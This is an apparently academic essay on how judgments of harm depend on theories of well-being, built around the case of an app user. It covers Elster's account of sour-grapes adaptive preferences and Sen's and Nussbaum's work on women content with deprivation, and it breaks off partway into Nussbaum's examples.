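# Adaptive preferences and harm to people whose desires are satisfied

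## How a judgment of harm depends on what makes a life go well

A person can get what they want and still seem to others to be worse off for it. Suppose Joan spends her evenings on an entertainment app. Nobody pushes her to, and she enjoys it. She would say this is how she wants to spend her evenings, but her brother thinks the app is harming her.

Philosophers have mostly argued about such disagreements using other cases: people who stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox with the sour grapes in Jon Elster's account; people who are content with severe deprivation; and people who acquire a desire only because somebody else means to satisfy it. Much of this literature is about adaptive preferences, which people form or change in response to a limited set of options. Philosophers dispute whether that history makes a preference defective. To decide whether anyone in these cases is harmed,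 we need a definition of harm and a view about what makes a life go well, which is harder to write down.

### The comparative account of harm

The usual definition works by comparison: an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it for an event e and a subject S, and compares how S fares given e with how S fares in the nearest possible world where e does not happen. In symbols, with W for S's well-being:

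e harms S if and only if W(S, given e) < W(S, without e)

The size of a harm is the difference between how well off a person is with the event and how well off they would have been without it. If they are better off with it, the event is a benefit. The definition concerns harm overall. A surgeon's incision is bad for the patient in one respect, because it hurts and takes weeks to heal, but if the operation cures them, they are better off than they would have been without it.

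Causal accounts, which rival comparative ones, define harming someone as causing them to be in a bad state. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, reject both kinds of account and define harm as adversely affecting a person's well-being, without reducing that to a comparison or a cause. Accounts that define harm as making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been still dominate the field, according to the philosopher Adam Wingårdh, whose abstract appears in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). But all of these definitions use "well-being", "worse off" or "bad state" without defining the term.

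Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person in itself, not only as a means to something else. Money is not part of well-being, though what people buy with it may be. The comparative account of harm does not specify what well-being consists of. Ben Bradley rejects the account on other grounds but considers this a merit, because people who disagree about what makes a life good can still share a definition of harm.

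De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, replies that the neutrality is an illusion, using a case of Bradley's. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker talks him into keeping them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so on the formula Batman harms him, which sounds wrong. If Robin also has clinical depression, his psychiatrist suggested golf and he cannot afford clubs, the charge of harm sounds much more plausible, although Robin is worse off without the clubs in both versions. De Villiers-Botha concludes that our judgments follow how the person is faring, which the bare comparison leaves out. A defender could answer that the added details only make Robin's loss bigger. Even if that is right, *Harm as negative prudential value* makes the more modest point that nobody can tell whether a person is worse off without some view of what makes a person better or worse off. Joan and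 her brother can accept the same definition of harm, agree on every fact about her evening, and still disagree about whether the app harmed her.

### Three accounts of well-being

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted the candidates into three families, and his division has become standard.

Hedonism is the view that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. The main reason to accept it is that it's hard to see how anything could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as the experience of writing a great novel, without your knowing that you were plugged in. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Hedonists can accept that this intuition is strong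 but explain it away by arguing that people get more pleasure from their projects when they value them for more than the pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at this one thought experiment.

On a desire account, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they desire, with stronger desires counting for more. The main reason to accept this, according to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), is that it is hard to believe we can benefit someone by giving her things that will never interest her. The account also handles the experience machine, because a person who wants to write a novel does not get what they want by hallucinating that they wrote one. Economists also liked it because choices reveal preferences, while pleasures are hard to measure. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls it perhaps the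 most popular theory of well-being. Summative versions add up all of a person's desires, global versions count only desires about life as a whole, and idealised versions count what the person would want if informed, rational or free of distorting influence.

Objective-list accounts hold that some things, such as health, friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list of goods includes rational activity, knowledge and being a good parent, and his sample bads include deception, manipulation and the loss of liberty or dignity. Martha Nussbaum has also proposed a well-known list. The main reason for holding such an account is that desire accounts seem to get the explanation backwards, since people want to write a great novel because they already think it worth doing. John Rawls's grass-counter example supports the same point. A brilliant mathematician,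 fully informed of her options, wants above all to count blades of grass, and a desire account implies that this may be the best life for her.

The standing complaint against objective lists is that they are elitist, since they could count something as good for a person who doesn't care about it at all. One reply is a mixed view that Parfit tentatively suggests at the end of his essay. On this view, it is good for someone to have knowledge, love and the rest while strongly wanting them, and either half alone may be worth little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an account of well-being has no direct moral implications, so Joan's brother could hold a demanding list and still think he has no right to interfere.

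### Getting what one wants and feeling satisfied

The word "satisfaction" has two meanings, which these accounts treat very differently. Desire satisfaction means that what a person wants is the case, whether or not they feel satisfied. Felt satisfaction is a feeling of contentment or a favourable rating of something. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) illustrates the difference with the example of a person who wants to have climbed Everest, not merely to believe that they have.

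Whether a person's desires are fulfilled and whether the person feels satisfied can differ in either direction. Parfit imagines an exile who worked hard at being a good parent and can never learn what became of the children. The children's lives go badly, partly because of the parent's mistakes. The exile may feel content to the end, even though one of their strongest desires was not fulfilled. *Harm as negative prudential value* gives a smaller example, a vegan who enjoys a delicious meal without knowing that it contains animal products. In the other direction, Parfit describes someone who wants a stranger to recover from an illness and never learns that the stranger did, so the desire is fulfilled without the person feeling any satisfaction from it.

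Desire theorists disagree about that last case. Parfit finds it implausible that the stranger's recovery improves the life of the person who wanted it, and considers a version of the theory that counts only desires about one's own life. Heathwood discusses another restriction, on which a desire counts only if the person is aware that it came true, but notes that this implies your spouse's affair does you no harm if you never discover it.

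When Joan gives the app five stars, she is reporting that she feels satisfied. A hedonist can take that as fairly direct evidence of her well-being. A desire theorist can rely on it only to the extent that Joan knows what she wants and whether she got it.

### One evening scored three ways

Suppose that without the app Joan would have read a novel and phoned a friend. The invented scores below for the two evenings illustrate the disagreement.

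| | Pleasure | Weighted desire satisfaction | List goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening with the app | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Evening without it | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Difference | +1 | +2 | −3 |

The app benefits Joan by 1 if the formula uses the pleasure scores and by 2 if it uses the desire scores. If it uses the objective-list scores, the app harms her by 3, because she lost the conversation and the book and gained little to make up for them. The facts are the same in every column, so Joan and her brother could both see the whole table and still disagree about whether the app harmed her.

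The columns belong to rival theories, so the fact that each evening totals 16 doesn't show that the evenings are equally good. A hedonist, for example, has no reason to give list goods any weight. Someone who thinks that pleasure, desire satisfaction and friendship all matter in themselves could combine the columns, but would have to defend the weights.

### Compared with what

We
 assumed that without the app Joan would have read the novel and made the phone call. Philosophers call the alternative with which we compare a person's actual condition the baseline, and changing it can reverse our judgment about whether she was harmed. If Joan would otherwise have opened a duller app, this one may not have harmed her. But it may have harmed her compared with a version that the designers could have built to stop after an hour, which would have left her time for the call.

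| Baseline (pleasure, desire, list) | Hedonism | Desire account | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel and phone call (5, 6, 5) | benefit of 1 | benefit of 2 | harm of 3 |
| Duller app (4, 5, 1) | benefit of 2 | benefit of 3 | benefit of 1 |
| Same app, stopping after an hour (7, 9, 4) | harm of 1 | harm of 1 | harm of 2 |

If the alternative is the duller app, the objective-list judgment changes from harm to benefit. Compared with the redesigned app, Joan is worse off on all three accounts, even though she had a pleasant evening and got much of what she wanted. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), a study of chatbots that people use for company, considers as alternatives both a world without the companion and a world with a differently designed one.

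Comparing Joan now with Joan before she installed the app can mislead us about whether it harmed her. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, illustrates the problem with a patient whose treatment slows a worsening disease. The treatment helps, even though the patient is worse off afterwards than before. A good baseline holds outside factors constant, as a medical trial does when it compares treated patients with untreated ones. If Joan has been growing lonelier for a year for unrelated reasons, a before-and-after comparison would wrongly blame the app for her loneliness.

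"What would have happened otherwise" is itself ambiguous. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, sets out three readings that the philosopher Alastair Norcross considered: the agent does nothing, the agent is absent, or everything stays as close as possible to how it was, minus the act. The last reading gives the wrong result when the agent would otherwise have done something worse. In Norcross's example, the basketball coach Bobby Knight chokes someone who irritated him, but would have assaulted her more violently if he hadn't taken anger-management classes. On that reading, the choking benefits her. By the same reasoning, a company could claim to benefit its users because the version it nearly released was worse. Immerman infers that the baseline should replace the act with something neutral, and proposes asking whether the person is worse off than if the agent had done nothing to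 them.

Norcross concludes, more radically, that the conversation fixes the baseline. Suppose a father's will leaves his son half the estate. Without a will the son would have inherited all of it, but given how he treated his father, he deserved none. On Norcross's view, it is true to say that the will harmed the son when people are discussing his plans for the whole sum, and that it benefited him when they are discussing how he treated his father. Eggleston defends the standard account against this view, and Norcross replies in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025) that Eggleston's view has some of the same problems. Whichever view is right, a judgment of harm is incomplete until the speaker names the baseline. Joan's brother, who is wondering whether to suggest that she delete the app, needs to compare her evening with one without it, while a designer needs to compare it with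 one spent on a redesigned version.

Comparing options in pairs can also produce a circular ranking. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with three tuberculosis treatments. Under a popular formal definition of harm, treatment B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. This cannot happen in the table above, because each account gives every evening a single score, but some definitions of harm don't use single scores.

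Desire accounts face a further complication, because what Joan wants may depend on which evening she has. Parfit imagines choosing between going to a party and staying home with *King Lear*, where he would never regret either choice. If a lack of regret showed that an evening was the better one, each evening would be better than the other. He proposes counting the preferences he would have in each alternative and how strong they would be. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have stayed in, staying in would be better for him. We can therefore conclude little from Joan's being glad that she spent the evening on the app until we know how glad she would have been to spend it on the novel and the call.

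### What the brother might mean

Joan's brother could have any of three complaints in mind, and they need different support.

He may mean that satisfying this desire frustrates weightier ones. Heathwood's example is a man who badly wants some cherry pie and does not know he has become allergic to cherries. If his desire for pie has a strength of 5, his desire not to feel sick 6, and his desire to go hiking tomorrow 4, and frustrated desires are subtracted, then eating the pie comes to 5 − 6 − 4 = −5 and leaving it comes to −5 + 6 + 4 = 5. The pie harms him on a plain desire account, and Heathwood can still grant that getting it was, taken by itself, good for him. This complaint fails against Joan's app on the stipulated figures, because her 8 already counts every desire that the evening frustrated.

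Joan's brother may mean that the desire arose in a way that deprives its satisfaction of value. Heathwood mentions subliminal advertising that brainwashes people into wanting a silly gadget, and asks whether getting the gadget really benefits them. Suppose that 5 of Joan's 8 points come from cravings that the app itself produced, and that her brother is right to discount them. Her score then falls to 3, below the 6 for the evening without the app, so the app harms her. He has reached that verdict by restricting which desires count, without using a list of goods. But the discount doesn't establish harm by itself. If the evening without the app had scored only 2, Joan would still be better off with the app.

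He may instead think that what Joan wants is bad for her, regardless of her desires. A hedonist can agree with him about things that cause pain. But if Joan both wants the thing and enjoys it, and no stronger desire or later pain counts against it, only an objective list theory can support his complaint. This complaint is also the most open to the charge of élitism. On the mixed view that Parfit suggests, it would succeed only if Joan would have wanted the book and the conversation while she was having them.

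### Four questions for any case

Before anyone can say whether a person who got what they wanted is worse off for it, they have to answer four questions.

1. What did the person want, and did they get it? A feeling of contentment or a high rating does not settle the second half.
2. How did the want arise? The answer matters only to someone who thinks that a desire's history can affect the value of satisfying it.
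3. Compared with what is the person better or worse off?
4. What follows on hedonism, on a desire account and on an objective list? Where all three give the same verdict, nobody has to choose between them first.

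## The fox and the grapes in Elster's account of adaptation

In Aesop's fable, a fox jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and walks off calling them sour. If he has really stopped wanting them, a desire account can't easily explain what he lost, because he has no unfulfilled desire for grapes. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster built an argument on this fable, first in the essay *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982) and then in the book *Sour Grapes* (1983).

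Elster criticizes the kind of utilitarianism that measures well-being by how far people get what they want and holds that we should choose whatever produces the greatest total well-being. A utilitarian of this kind who was sharing out the grapes would see no loss in leaving the fox out, since the fox thinks they are sour. Elster objects that the fox thinks so only because he was convinced he would never get any, so his preference can't justify excluding him.

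In a preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Richard Holton divides the objection into two parts. First, if people's preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so the advice to satisfy preferences would not help us choose what to do. Second, satisfying an adapted preference does not seem good enough, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes. The second part concerns the fox's well-being, but Elster's main example supports a different conclusion.

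### The Industrial Revolution

Historians disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution made British people better or worse off between 1750 and 1850. They look at wages, illness, deaths and employment. Elster adds that anyone who cares about want satisfaction must also ask what people had come to want. If wants grew faster than the means of satisfying them, people could have become richer but more frustrated.

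Elster compares three societies: a pre-industrial one (x), an industrial one (y), and one in which industry's benefits are larger or reach more people (z). People's wants depend on which society they live in. He specifies only the order of the totals, so the numbers below are invented to fit that order.

| Total want satisfaction | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pre-industrial wants | 10 | 7 | 6 |
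| By industrial wants | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people live in society x, which they rank as the best of the three. Afterwards they live in y, which they now prefer to x, and they would like z even more. But their utility has fallen from 10 to 6. Elster paraphrases how they might feel as "We were happier before we got these fancy new things", although they would now be miserable without them.

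An ordinal utilitarian, who uses only people's rankings, can't recommend either x or y, because the old wants favour x and the new ones favour y. A cardinal utilitarian, who adds up amounts of satisfaction, compares the 10 with the 6 and has to recommend x. Elster finds this unacceptable. He thinks that people who stopped resigning themselves to their lot gained autonomy, meaning roughly that their wants became more their own, and that a large enough gain in autonomy can outweigh a loss of satisfaction. He argues that we shouldn't want people to tranquillise themselves by wanting less, just as we don't want to solve social problems with tranquillisers.

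In this argument, Elster grants that people may have become worse off. He objects that utilitarians leave out autonomy, which they could do while still measuring well-being correctly. He says in a footnote that adaptive preferences detract from welfare as well as from freedom, but the Industrial Revolution example can't support this, because the people with adapted wants in that example have more welfare.

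Elster also concedes that the frustration may have come from unrealistic hopes, which a utilitarian could perhaps dismiss as irrational. He cites *The American Soldier*, a study which found that soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive hopes raised by frequent promotions. Elster suggests that frequent promotions may instead have freed soldiers to want promotion. He sees no simple way to separate these explanations, because wanting something and thinking it likely reinforce each other.

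### How a preference adapts

The process starts when someone wants what they can't have, which is hard to live with. On Elster's account, something like a drive then reduces the tension, usually by lowering the person's opinion of the unavailable thing. He compares this to the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory that people adjust their attitudes to reduce the discomfort of holding conflicting ones. The person doesn't direct the process, which happens "behind my back", as Elster puts it. It also tends to overshoot, so people end up wanting less than they could get.

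Character planning can begin with the same frustration, but the person notices it, understands its cause and sets out to change what they want. They act on a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. Elster imagines a man in a less than perfect marriage. He may dwell on the faults of the wise and beautiful women who turned him down, or he may cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Adaptation usually works in the first way, and character planning aims at the second. Both relieve his frustration, but Elster thinks planning leaves him better off because he gets more out of his marriage. Elster also thinks people need some unsatisfied wants to be happy, and that adaptation tends to remove too many.

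Precommitment reverses the order of adaptation, because the desire comes first and people restrict their options to protect it. Some couples, for example, marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. If they later want to stay, they may still have the desire that led them to marry. But precommitment can also lead to adaptation, since after twenty years the couple may want to stay only because leaving has become so difficult.

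Elster separates adaptation from manipulation by asking whose interests explain the change. The political theorist Steven Lukes had suggested that the supreme form of power is getting other people to have the desires you want them to have. Elster agrees that rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but he follows the historian Paul Veyne in doubting that rulers can produce this contentment deliberately. He argues that subjects adapt because they themselves find constant frustration intolerable. He condemns outright the deliberate manipulation of another person's wants as a violation of autonomy.

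Rationalisation changes what a person believes about their situation, whereas adaptation changes how they value it. A man who misses a promotion is rationalising if he tells himself that his superiors fear his ability. If he decides that the top job isn't worth having, his preference has adapted. If he rearranges his life to enjoy the free time that the lesser job leaves him, he is doing what Elster calls character planning.

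By this standard, the fox is often a poor example of what Elster named after him. Bovens (2021), in *Self-Management*, points out that the fable has no original version and that the fox changes his tastes in some tellings, his beliefs in others, and his framing of the situation in others. In La Fontaine's French version, which Elster quotes, the fox mistakenly calls ripe grapes too green. He would be a case of adaptation only if he knew that they were ripe and had stopped caring for ripe grapes.

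Some people react in the opposite way and want things because they can't have them. Elster calls these preferences counteradaptive. Someone might want to live in London whenever he is in Paris, and in Paris whenever he is in London. Elster's most striking example, which he takes from the economist von Weizsäcker, is a person obsessed with novelty who accepts a series of trades. Here are his holdings of two goods after each trade:

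(1/2, 3/2) → (3/4, 1/2) → (1/4, 3/4) → (3/8, 1/4)

Each trade gives him more of whichever good he had less of, so each looks to him like an improvement. By the end he has less of both goods than he started with. As long as he would rather have more of both goods than less, he is worse off even though he got what he wanted at every step, and we can explain why without appealing to autonomy. Elster finds counteradaptive preferences less troubling for ethics because losing them improves both autonomy and welfare, whereas losing an adaptive preference may improve autonomy but reduce welfare.

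### Tests for an adapted preference

A farm worker who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned what city life is like, or he may have got used to what he has. To distinguish these, Elster imagines sending him back. If he then prefers the countryside again merely because he is there, his preferences were adapting to his circumstances. If he still prefers the city, he probably learned something. In the fox's case, we could lower the vine and see whether he wants the grapes again. Elster treats this only as a rough guide, because addictions can be irreversible without involving any learning, and people can lose preferences they learned from experience.

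He tentatively proposes a more formal condition. Let P₁ be a person's strict preferences when one set of options is available, and P₂ their strict preferences when another set is available. Their preferences are autonomous only if there are no two alternatives x and y, available or not, for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x

This condition allows a change in what is available to turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference, but not to reverse a preference. Suppose a free man would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Inside the camp, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being free, with being a prisoner last. He fails the test because he has reversed his ranking of being free and being a guard. Had he become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster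 would credit him with truly Stoic self-mastery. Likewise, a fox who preferred having the grapes can pass if he becomes indifferent to them, but fails if he comes to prefer going without them.

The remaining tests come from Elster's discussion of freedom. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin had argued that freedom can't simply be the ability to do what one wants, because then conditioning people to want less could make them freer. Elster accepts this objection for conditioning and adaptation, but not for people who deliberately reshape their own wants. He therefore defines a free person as someone free to do everything they autonomously want to do. He admits that he can't define autonomous wants, but he can rule out adaptation in particular cases. If someone wants to do something and knows that they are free to do it or not, necessity can't explain why they want it. Wanting many things they can't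 have is also a good sign, because their wants are then not generally shrinking to fit their situation.

These tests don't transfer neatly to well-being. It makes sense to say that freedom of worship includes the freedom not to worship, but the option of not eating a meal adds little to the good of eating it, and people nearly always have that option anyway. For well-being, Elster claims only that people's wants are more likely to have adapted the fewer options they have and the less they want beyond those options. He concludes that ethics must take history into account, because two people with identical preferences may have acquired them in very different ways.

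The test of lowering the vine is informative about well-being even for someone who doesn't care about autonomy, though Elster doesn't emphasise this use. If the fox's appetite returns as soon as he can reach the grapes, he will enjoy them and get something he wants. A utilitarian who looked only at what the fox wanted beforehand would have missed that benefit.

### Where to draw the line

Elster's critics have mostly asked what distinguishes adaptation from character planning. Luc Bovens, in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), looks for the difference in whether the person's resulting preferences are coherent. Someone with sour grapes changes their mind about a particular thing but not about things of that kind, so their preferences no longer fit together. A fox might still think that sweetness and ripeness make grapes worth eating, yet not want this sweet, ripe bunch. A character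 planner also revises the reasons behind the preference, so that the new ranking fits the rest of what they care about.

Incoherence is a fault in someone's reasoning, but it doesn't necessarily make them worse off. They might make bad choices because of it, like the man trading away his goods, or they might never face a choice where it mattered. Someone with coherent preferences can also have a miserable life.

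David Zimmerman thinks the content of a preference doesn't show whether it is autonomous. In *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003), he argues that people sometimes lose autonomy even when they induce preferences in themselves. He therefore finds it too simple to assume, as is usual, that people are responsible for preferences they build up in themselves but not for those others induce in them by hypnosis or conditioning. He worries that character planning, as Elster describes it, could include what Zimmerman calls self-abnegation, in which someone left with far fewer options consciously gets rid of the desires that make them unhappy. For example, a prisoner might train himself not to want visitors because the prison allows none. He does this knowingly, yet his case seems much more troubling than that of the husband who learns to appreciate his wife.

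The prisoner is very likely worse off than he would be with visitors, but that is because he has none. The same would be true if he had stopped wanting them without noticing. Zimmerman's case therefore gives us a reason to look at what someone's circumstances have taken from them, as well as how they reacted.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks Elster never properly explained why. Colburn attributes the loss of autonomy to covert influence, in which a person is necessarily unaware of what explains their preference. The fox can't admit to himself that he despises the grapes because they are out of reach, since his contempt comforts him only while he thinks it is about the grapes themselves. Colburn compares this with advertising that works through an unconscious association that wouldn't survive the buyer's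 scrutiny. In both cases, the person hasn't decided for themselves what to want. A character planner, who deliberately shapes their own desires, does make that decision, even if the method is covert. For example, someone who fails to change their own desires could knowingly hire an expert in covert persuasion to do it, and the decision would still be theirs.

This explains what goes wrong better than Elster's contrast between causes and intentions does, because it identifies what the person lacks. But Colburn offers it as an account of autonomy. Imagine two clerks who like their quiet jobs equally and do equally well in them. One thought about promotion and decided against it, while the other lost interest in it without noticing after being passed over. The second clerk is less autonomous on Colburn's view. A hedonist would still call them equally well off, and so would a desire theorist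 who ignores where desires come from. Someone who puts autonomy on an objective list could say that the second clerk's life lacks something good. On an idealised desire account, it matters whether he would still like the job after learning why he came to like it.

### When it is wise to stop wanting something

Donald Bruckner's 2009 defence of adaptive preferences centres on that last question. According to Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), Bruckner holds that a preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, however they acquired it and whether or not they have actually reflected. On this view, if the second clerk would still want to keep the job after looking back over the whole story, his preference gives him a real reason to keep it.

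If a moment's thought counts as reflection, people could endorse thoroughly confused preferences, but if reflection requires knowing everything relevant about the alternatives, hardly anyone's preferences would pass. Adaptation can also influence the reflection that is supposed to check it, since a clerk may find the case for the quiet job convincing because the clerk has fully adapted.

Breakey offers a case that separates a preference's origin from its value. Amy's parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent for tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. She is now an adult, free of them, and loves the game. Banning her from playing would do her real harm. This seems right, and it counts against the view that satisfying a desire is worthless to a person who acquired it under pressure. Her parents may still have harmed her by taking away the childhood she would otherwise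 have had, a harm that could remain even if she is now glad to be good at tennis.

Breakey argues more broadly that giving up a hopeless desire is often wise. He takes this from the Stoics and Epicureans, the main ethical schools of the Hellenistic period, who held that people are happier when they don't want what they are unlikely to get. An unattainable desire causes disappointment when the person fails, and anxiety while the outcome depends on luck or other people. Some desires are uncomfortable just to have, like an itch. Pursuing a hopeless desire also takes time and effort that could go toward satisfying others. The Stoic Epictetus added that whoever can give or withhold what you want is your master, so wanting less can make you freer.

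Breakey calls this Hellenistic adaptation and distinguishes it from sour grapes. It is sensible to conclude "I would do better not to want those grapes", but someone who concludes "nobody should want those grapes" has formed a belief without evidence. Breakey thinks that many of Elster's examples involve a third process, in which people never lose the desire but suppress it with scorn, rehearsing the thing's defects until they feel only distaste. This would explain why the change overshoots and why the desire comes back so quickly when the thing becomes available.

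If Breakey is right about those examples, they are not a problem for desire accounts in the way Elster supposed. The scornful fox still wants the grapes, so denying him them frustrates his desire. A utilitarian who took him at his word would be mistaken about his desires, but would not need a better theory of well-being.

Breakey and Colburn disagree about people who adapt without much thought. Under Colburn's strict definition, people are less autonomous if the explanation of their preference has to stay hidden from them. Breakey allows Hellenistic adaptation to be largely unconscious and still presumes that it is autonomous, because most people care about being happy and would endorse a change that made them happier. He points out that people often have some idea of what they are doing even without following a Stoic training programme, as when they burn an old lover's photographs or tell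 themselves to grow up. The presumption fails if the person was badly informed. Epictetus describes girls who learn from men's flattery to stake their hopes on being attractive, and Breakey suggests that they misjudge both how long being attractive will make them happy and what else might.

Elster also limits what an adapted preference can justify. It is a good reason to let someone decide what happens to them, but a poor basis for deciding what to offer other people. If a fox has come to be content without grapes, we shouldn't force them on him, but we should still help other foxes reach them. Philosophers who write about women's contentment with severe deprivation have argued this point most forcefully, although they often judge such preferences by their content rather than their origin.

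Breakey gives good reasons to think that people who adapt are better off than they would be if they kept wanting what they can't have, but he doesn't show that they are as well off as they would have been if they had got it.

### The fox under the four questions

The fox wanted the grapes and did not get them. Breakey's scornful fox still has an unfulfilled desire, unlike a fox who has truly lost his taste for grapes. La Fontaine's fox is also nearly dying of hunger, so whatever he says about the grapes, he presumably still wants something to eat.

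The fox became indifferent to the grapes because he couldn't reach them, through a process he neither chose nor noticed. This makes him less autonomous on Elster's and Colburn's views. For Bruckner, whether he is less autonomous depends on whether he would stand by his indifference once he understood it.

Suppose that, on a desire account, getting the grapes while wanting them is worth 5 to the fox, wanting them but not getting them is worth −5, and not wanting them is worth 0.

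| What the fox's indifference is compared with | Desire score of the alternative | Verdict on the fox's 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Still wanting grapes he can't reach | −5 | better off by 5 |
| Wanting the grapes and getting them | 5 | worse off by 5 |
| Getting the grapes after losing all taste for them | 0 | no difference |

The first row supports Breakey, since losing the desire benefits the fox as long as the grapes stay out of reach. The second supports Holton's remark that the fox would have done better with the grapes. Both can be right because Breakey is assessing the loss of the desire and Holton the loss of the grapes. Whether giving the fox grapes now would produce the second result or the third depends on whether his appetite would come back. Lowering the vine would test this. The second row assumes that it is better to have a desire and satisfy it than never to have had it. Parfit challenges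 this assumption with the case of an addict whose supply never runs out.

The three accounts of well-being agree that La Fontaine's starving fox is worse off without the grapes, because he feels the pain of hunger, his desire for food goes unfulfilled and his health suffers. They can disagree about a well-fed fox who has permanently lost his taste for grapes. A hedonist would say he misses no pleasure by going without them, and a desire theorist would say he misses nothing he wants. An objective-list theorist could still object to how he lost the taste, but only by arguing that autonomy is itself good for him.

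## Women content with deprivation in the work of Sen and Nussbaum

In 1944, the year after famine struck Bengal, 48.5% of widowers in a health survey near Calcutta described themselves as "ill" or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Yet the widows were more malnourished and had more of the health problems that malnutrition causes, as Begon explains in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015). The economist Amartya Sen used the survey's figures in his book *Commodities and Capabilities*. He almost certainly took them from Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949), a report that bears the name of the All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health.

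If the two groups were the same size, an official assigning doctors by these answers would send about nineteen to the widowers for every one to the widows. Sen's explanation is that women in these families were used to going without food and care, so they expected less and felt satisfied with less.

The figures fit other explanations too. A widow may have felt unwell and thought it not worth mentioning to a stranger, or she may have taken "indifferent" to mean something worse than her usual tiredness. A hedonist can say that she was suffering if she felt ill and kept quiet, but has less basis for saying she was badly off if she felt fine. Her answer also doesn't show what she wanted, because someone can rate her health as good and still want it to be better. The survey is therefore strong evidence against using people's ratings to measure their well-being, but weaker evidence against desire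 accounts.

### Why Sen distrusts contentment

In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) grants that happiness is valuable but denies that it is all that matters. He imagines someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but who is satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen can't believe that this person is doing well just because he feels satisfied. A hedonist could reply that illness and overwork usually hurt, so few people in that position are as happy as Sen supposes.

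Sen thinks desires are also poor evidence of how well off people are, because people tend to stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. His "tamed housewife" may get the little she wants and still not be doing well. The problem is worst when we compare people. Suppose a landlord wants a second car with a strength of 8, and his tenant's wife wants a second daily meal with a strength of 2. A planner who tried to satisfy the strongest desires would buy the car. Sen accepts that these strengths might be measurable, but objects that the measurements would give a distorted picture of how well off the two people are.

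This problem differs from Elster's complaint about the fox, which concerned how a preference arose. Even if the tenant's wife had lowered her hopes deliberately, through what Elster calls character planning, her score of 2 would still mislead the planner.

Sen also distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. He points out that a person can learn to be happy without something and still value it. This gives him a partial answer to the charge of paternalism. If a widow who never complains would say on reflection that being well nourished matters, someone who helps her to eat better is acting on the widow's own values. Sen accepts that the charge arises when we reject what a person values, rather than what she feels or wants.

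Sen proposes to look at people's functionings and capabilities instead of their happiness or desires. Functionings are what people manage to do and be, and capabilities are their real opportunities to do and be those things. He also prefers this approach to comparing incomes, because people need different amounts of money to live equally well. In his example, one poor man earns more and eats more than another but is more undernourished, because he has a parasitic disease and a faster metabolism.

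### How low expectations affect what women get

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, argues that contentment can help cause deprivation as well as hide it. Observers had often reported that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer by describing her family's. Some writers concluded that the idea of personal welfare made no sense in her society. Sen replies that undernourishment is bad for her whether or not she thinks about her personal welfare, and that not thinking about it helps keep shares within the family unequal.

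He explains this by treating the household as a place where people cooperate but also bargain. In the mathematician John Nash's model of bargaining, two people choose the division that maximises the product of what each gains by reaching agreement. Sen suggests that family members may bargain over what they perceive as their interests, which can differ from their well-being. Suppose a wife and husband are dividing ten units of food, and neither gets any if they fail to agree. If she gets x units and each of them cares only about their own share, they maximise

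x × (10 − x)

which gives her 5 units. Now suppose that she counts her husband's food as part of her own interest, giving it a weight of ¼ and her own food ¾, while he still counts only his own. They then maximise

(¾x + ¼(10 − x)) × (10 − x)

which gives her 2.5 units. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate Sen's general claim that a person who attaches less value to her own well-being will tend to get a worse deal.

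Sen cites two studies of working women that fit this account. Maria Mies found that lace makers in Narsapur, who produced for the world market, regarded their work as a supplement to their husbands' and could not bargain for a just wage. Most of the women Zarina Bhatty studied, who made cigarettes in Allahabad, said their families treated them better because they brought in money. Neither finding isolates the effect of a woman's perceptions, because an income also makes it easier for her to leave.

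Some of the resulting deprivation is visible in figures that do not depend on what women say about themselves. Sen calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's.

### Vasanti, Jayamma and the women near Mahabubnagar

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed her own version of the capability approach, partly from conversations with poor women in India. She tells their stories in *Women and Human Development* (2000) and discusses them in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001).

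Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She found the beatings painful and bad, but thought women had to put up with such things. She eventually left him and came to believe firmly that nobody had a right to treat her that way.

Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln. Women there did heavier work than men for less pay and were not promoted. She neither protested nor considered this wrong, because she saw it as the way things were.

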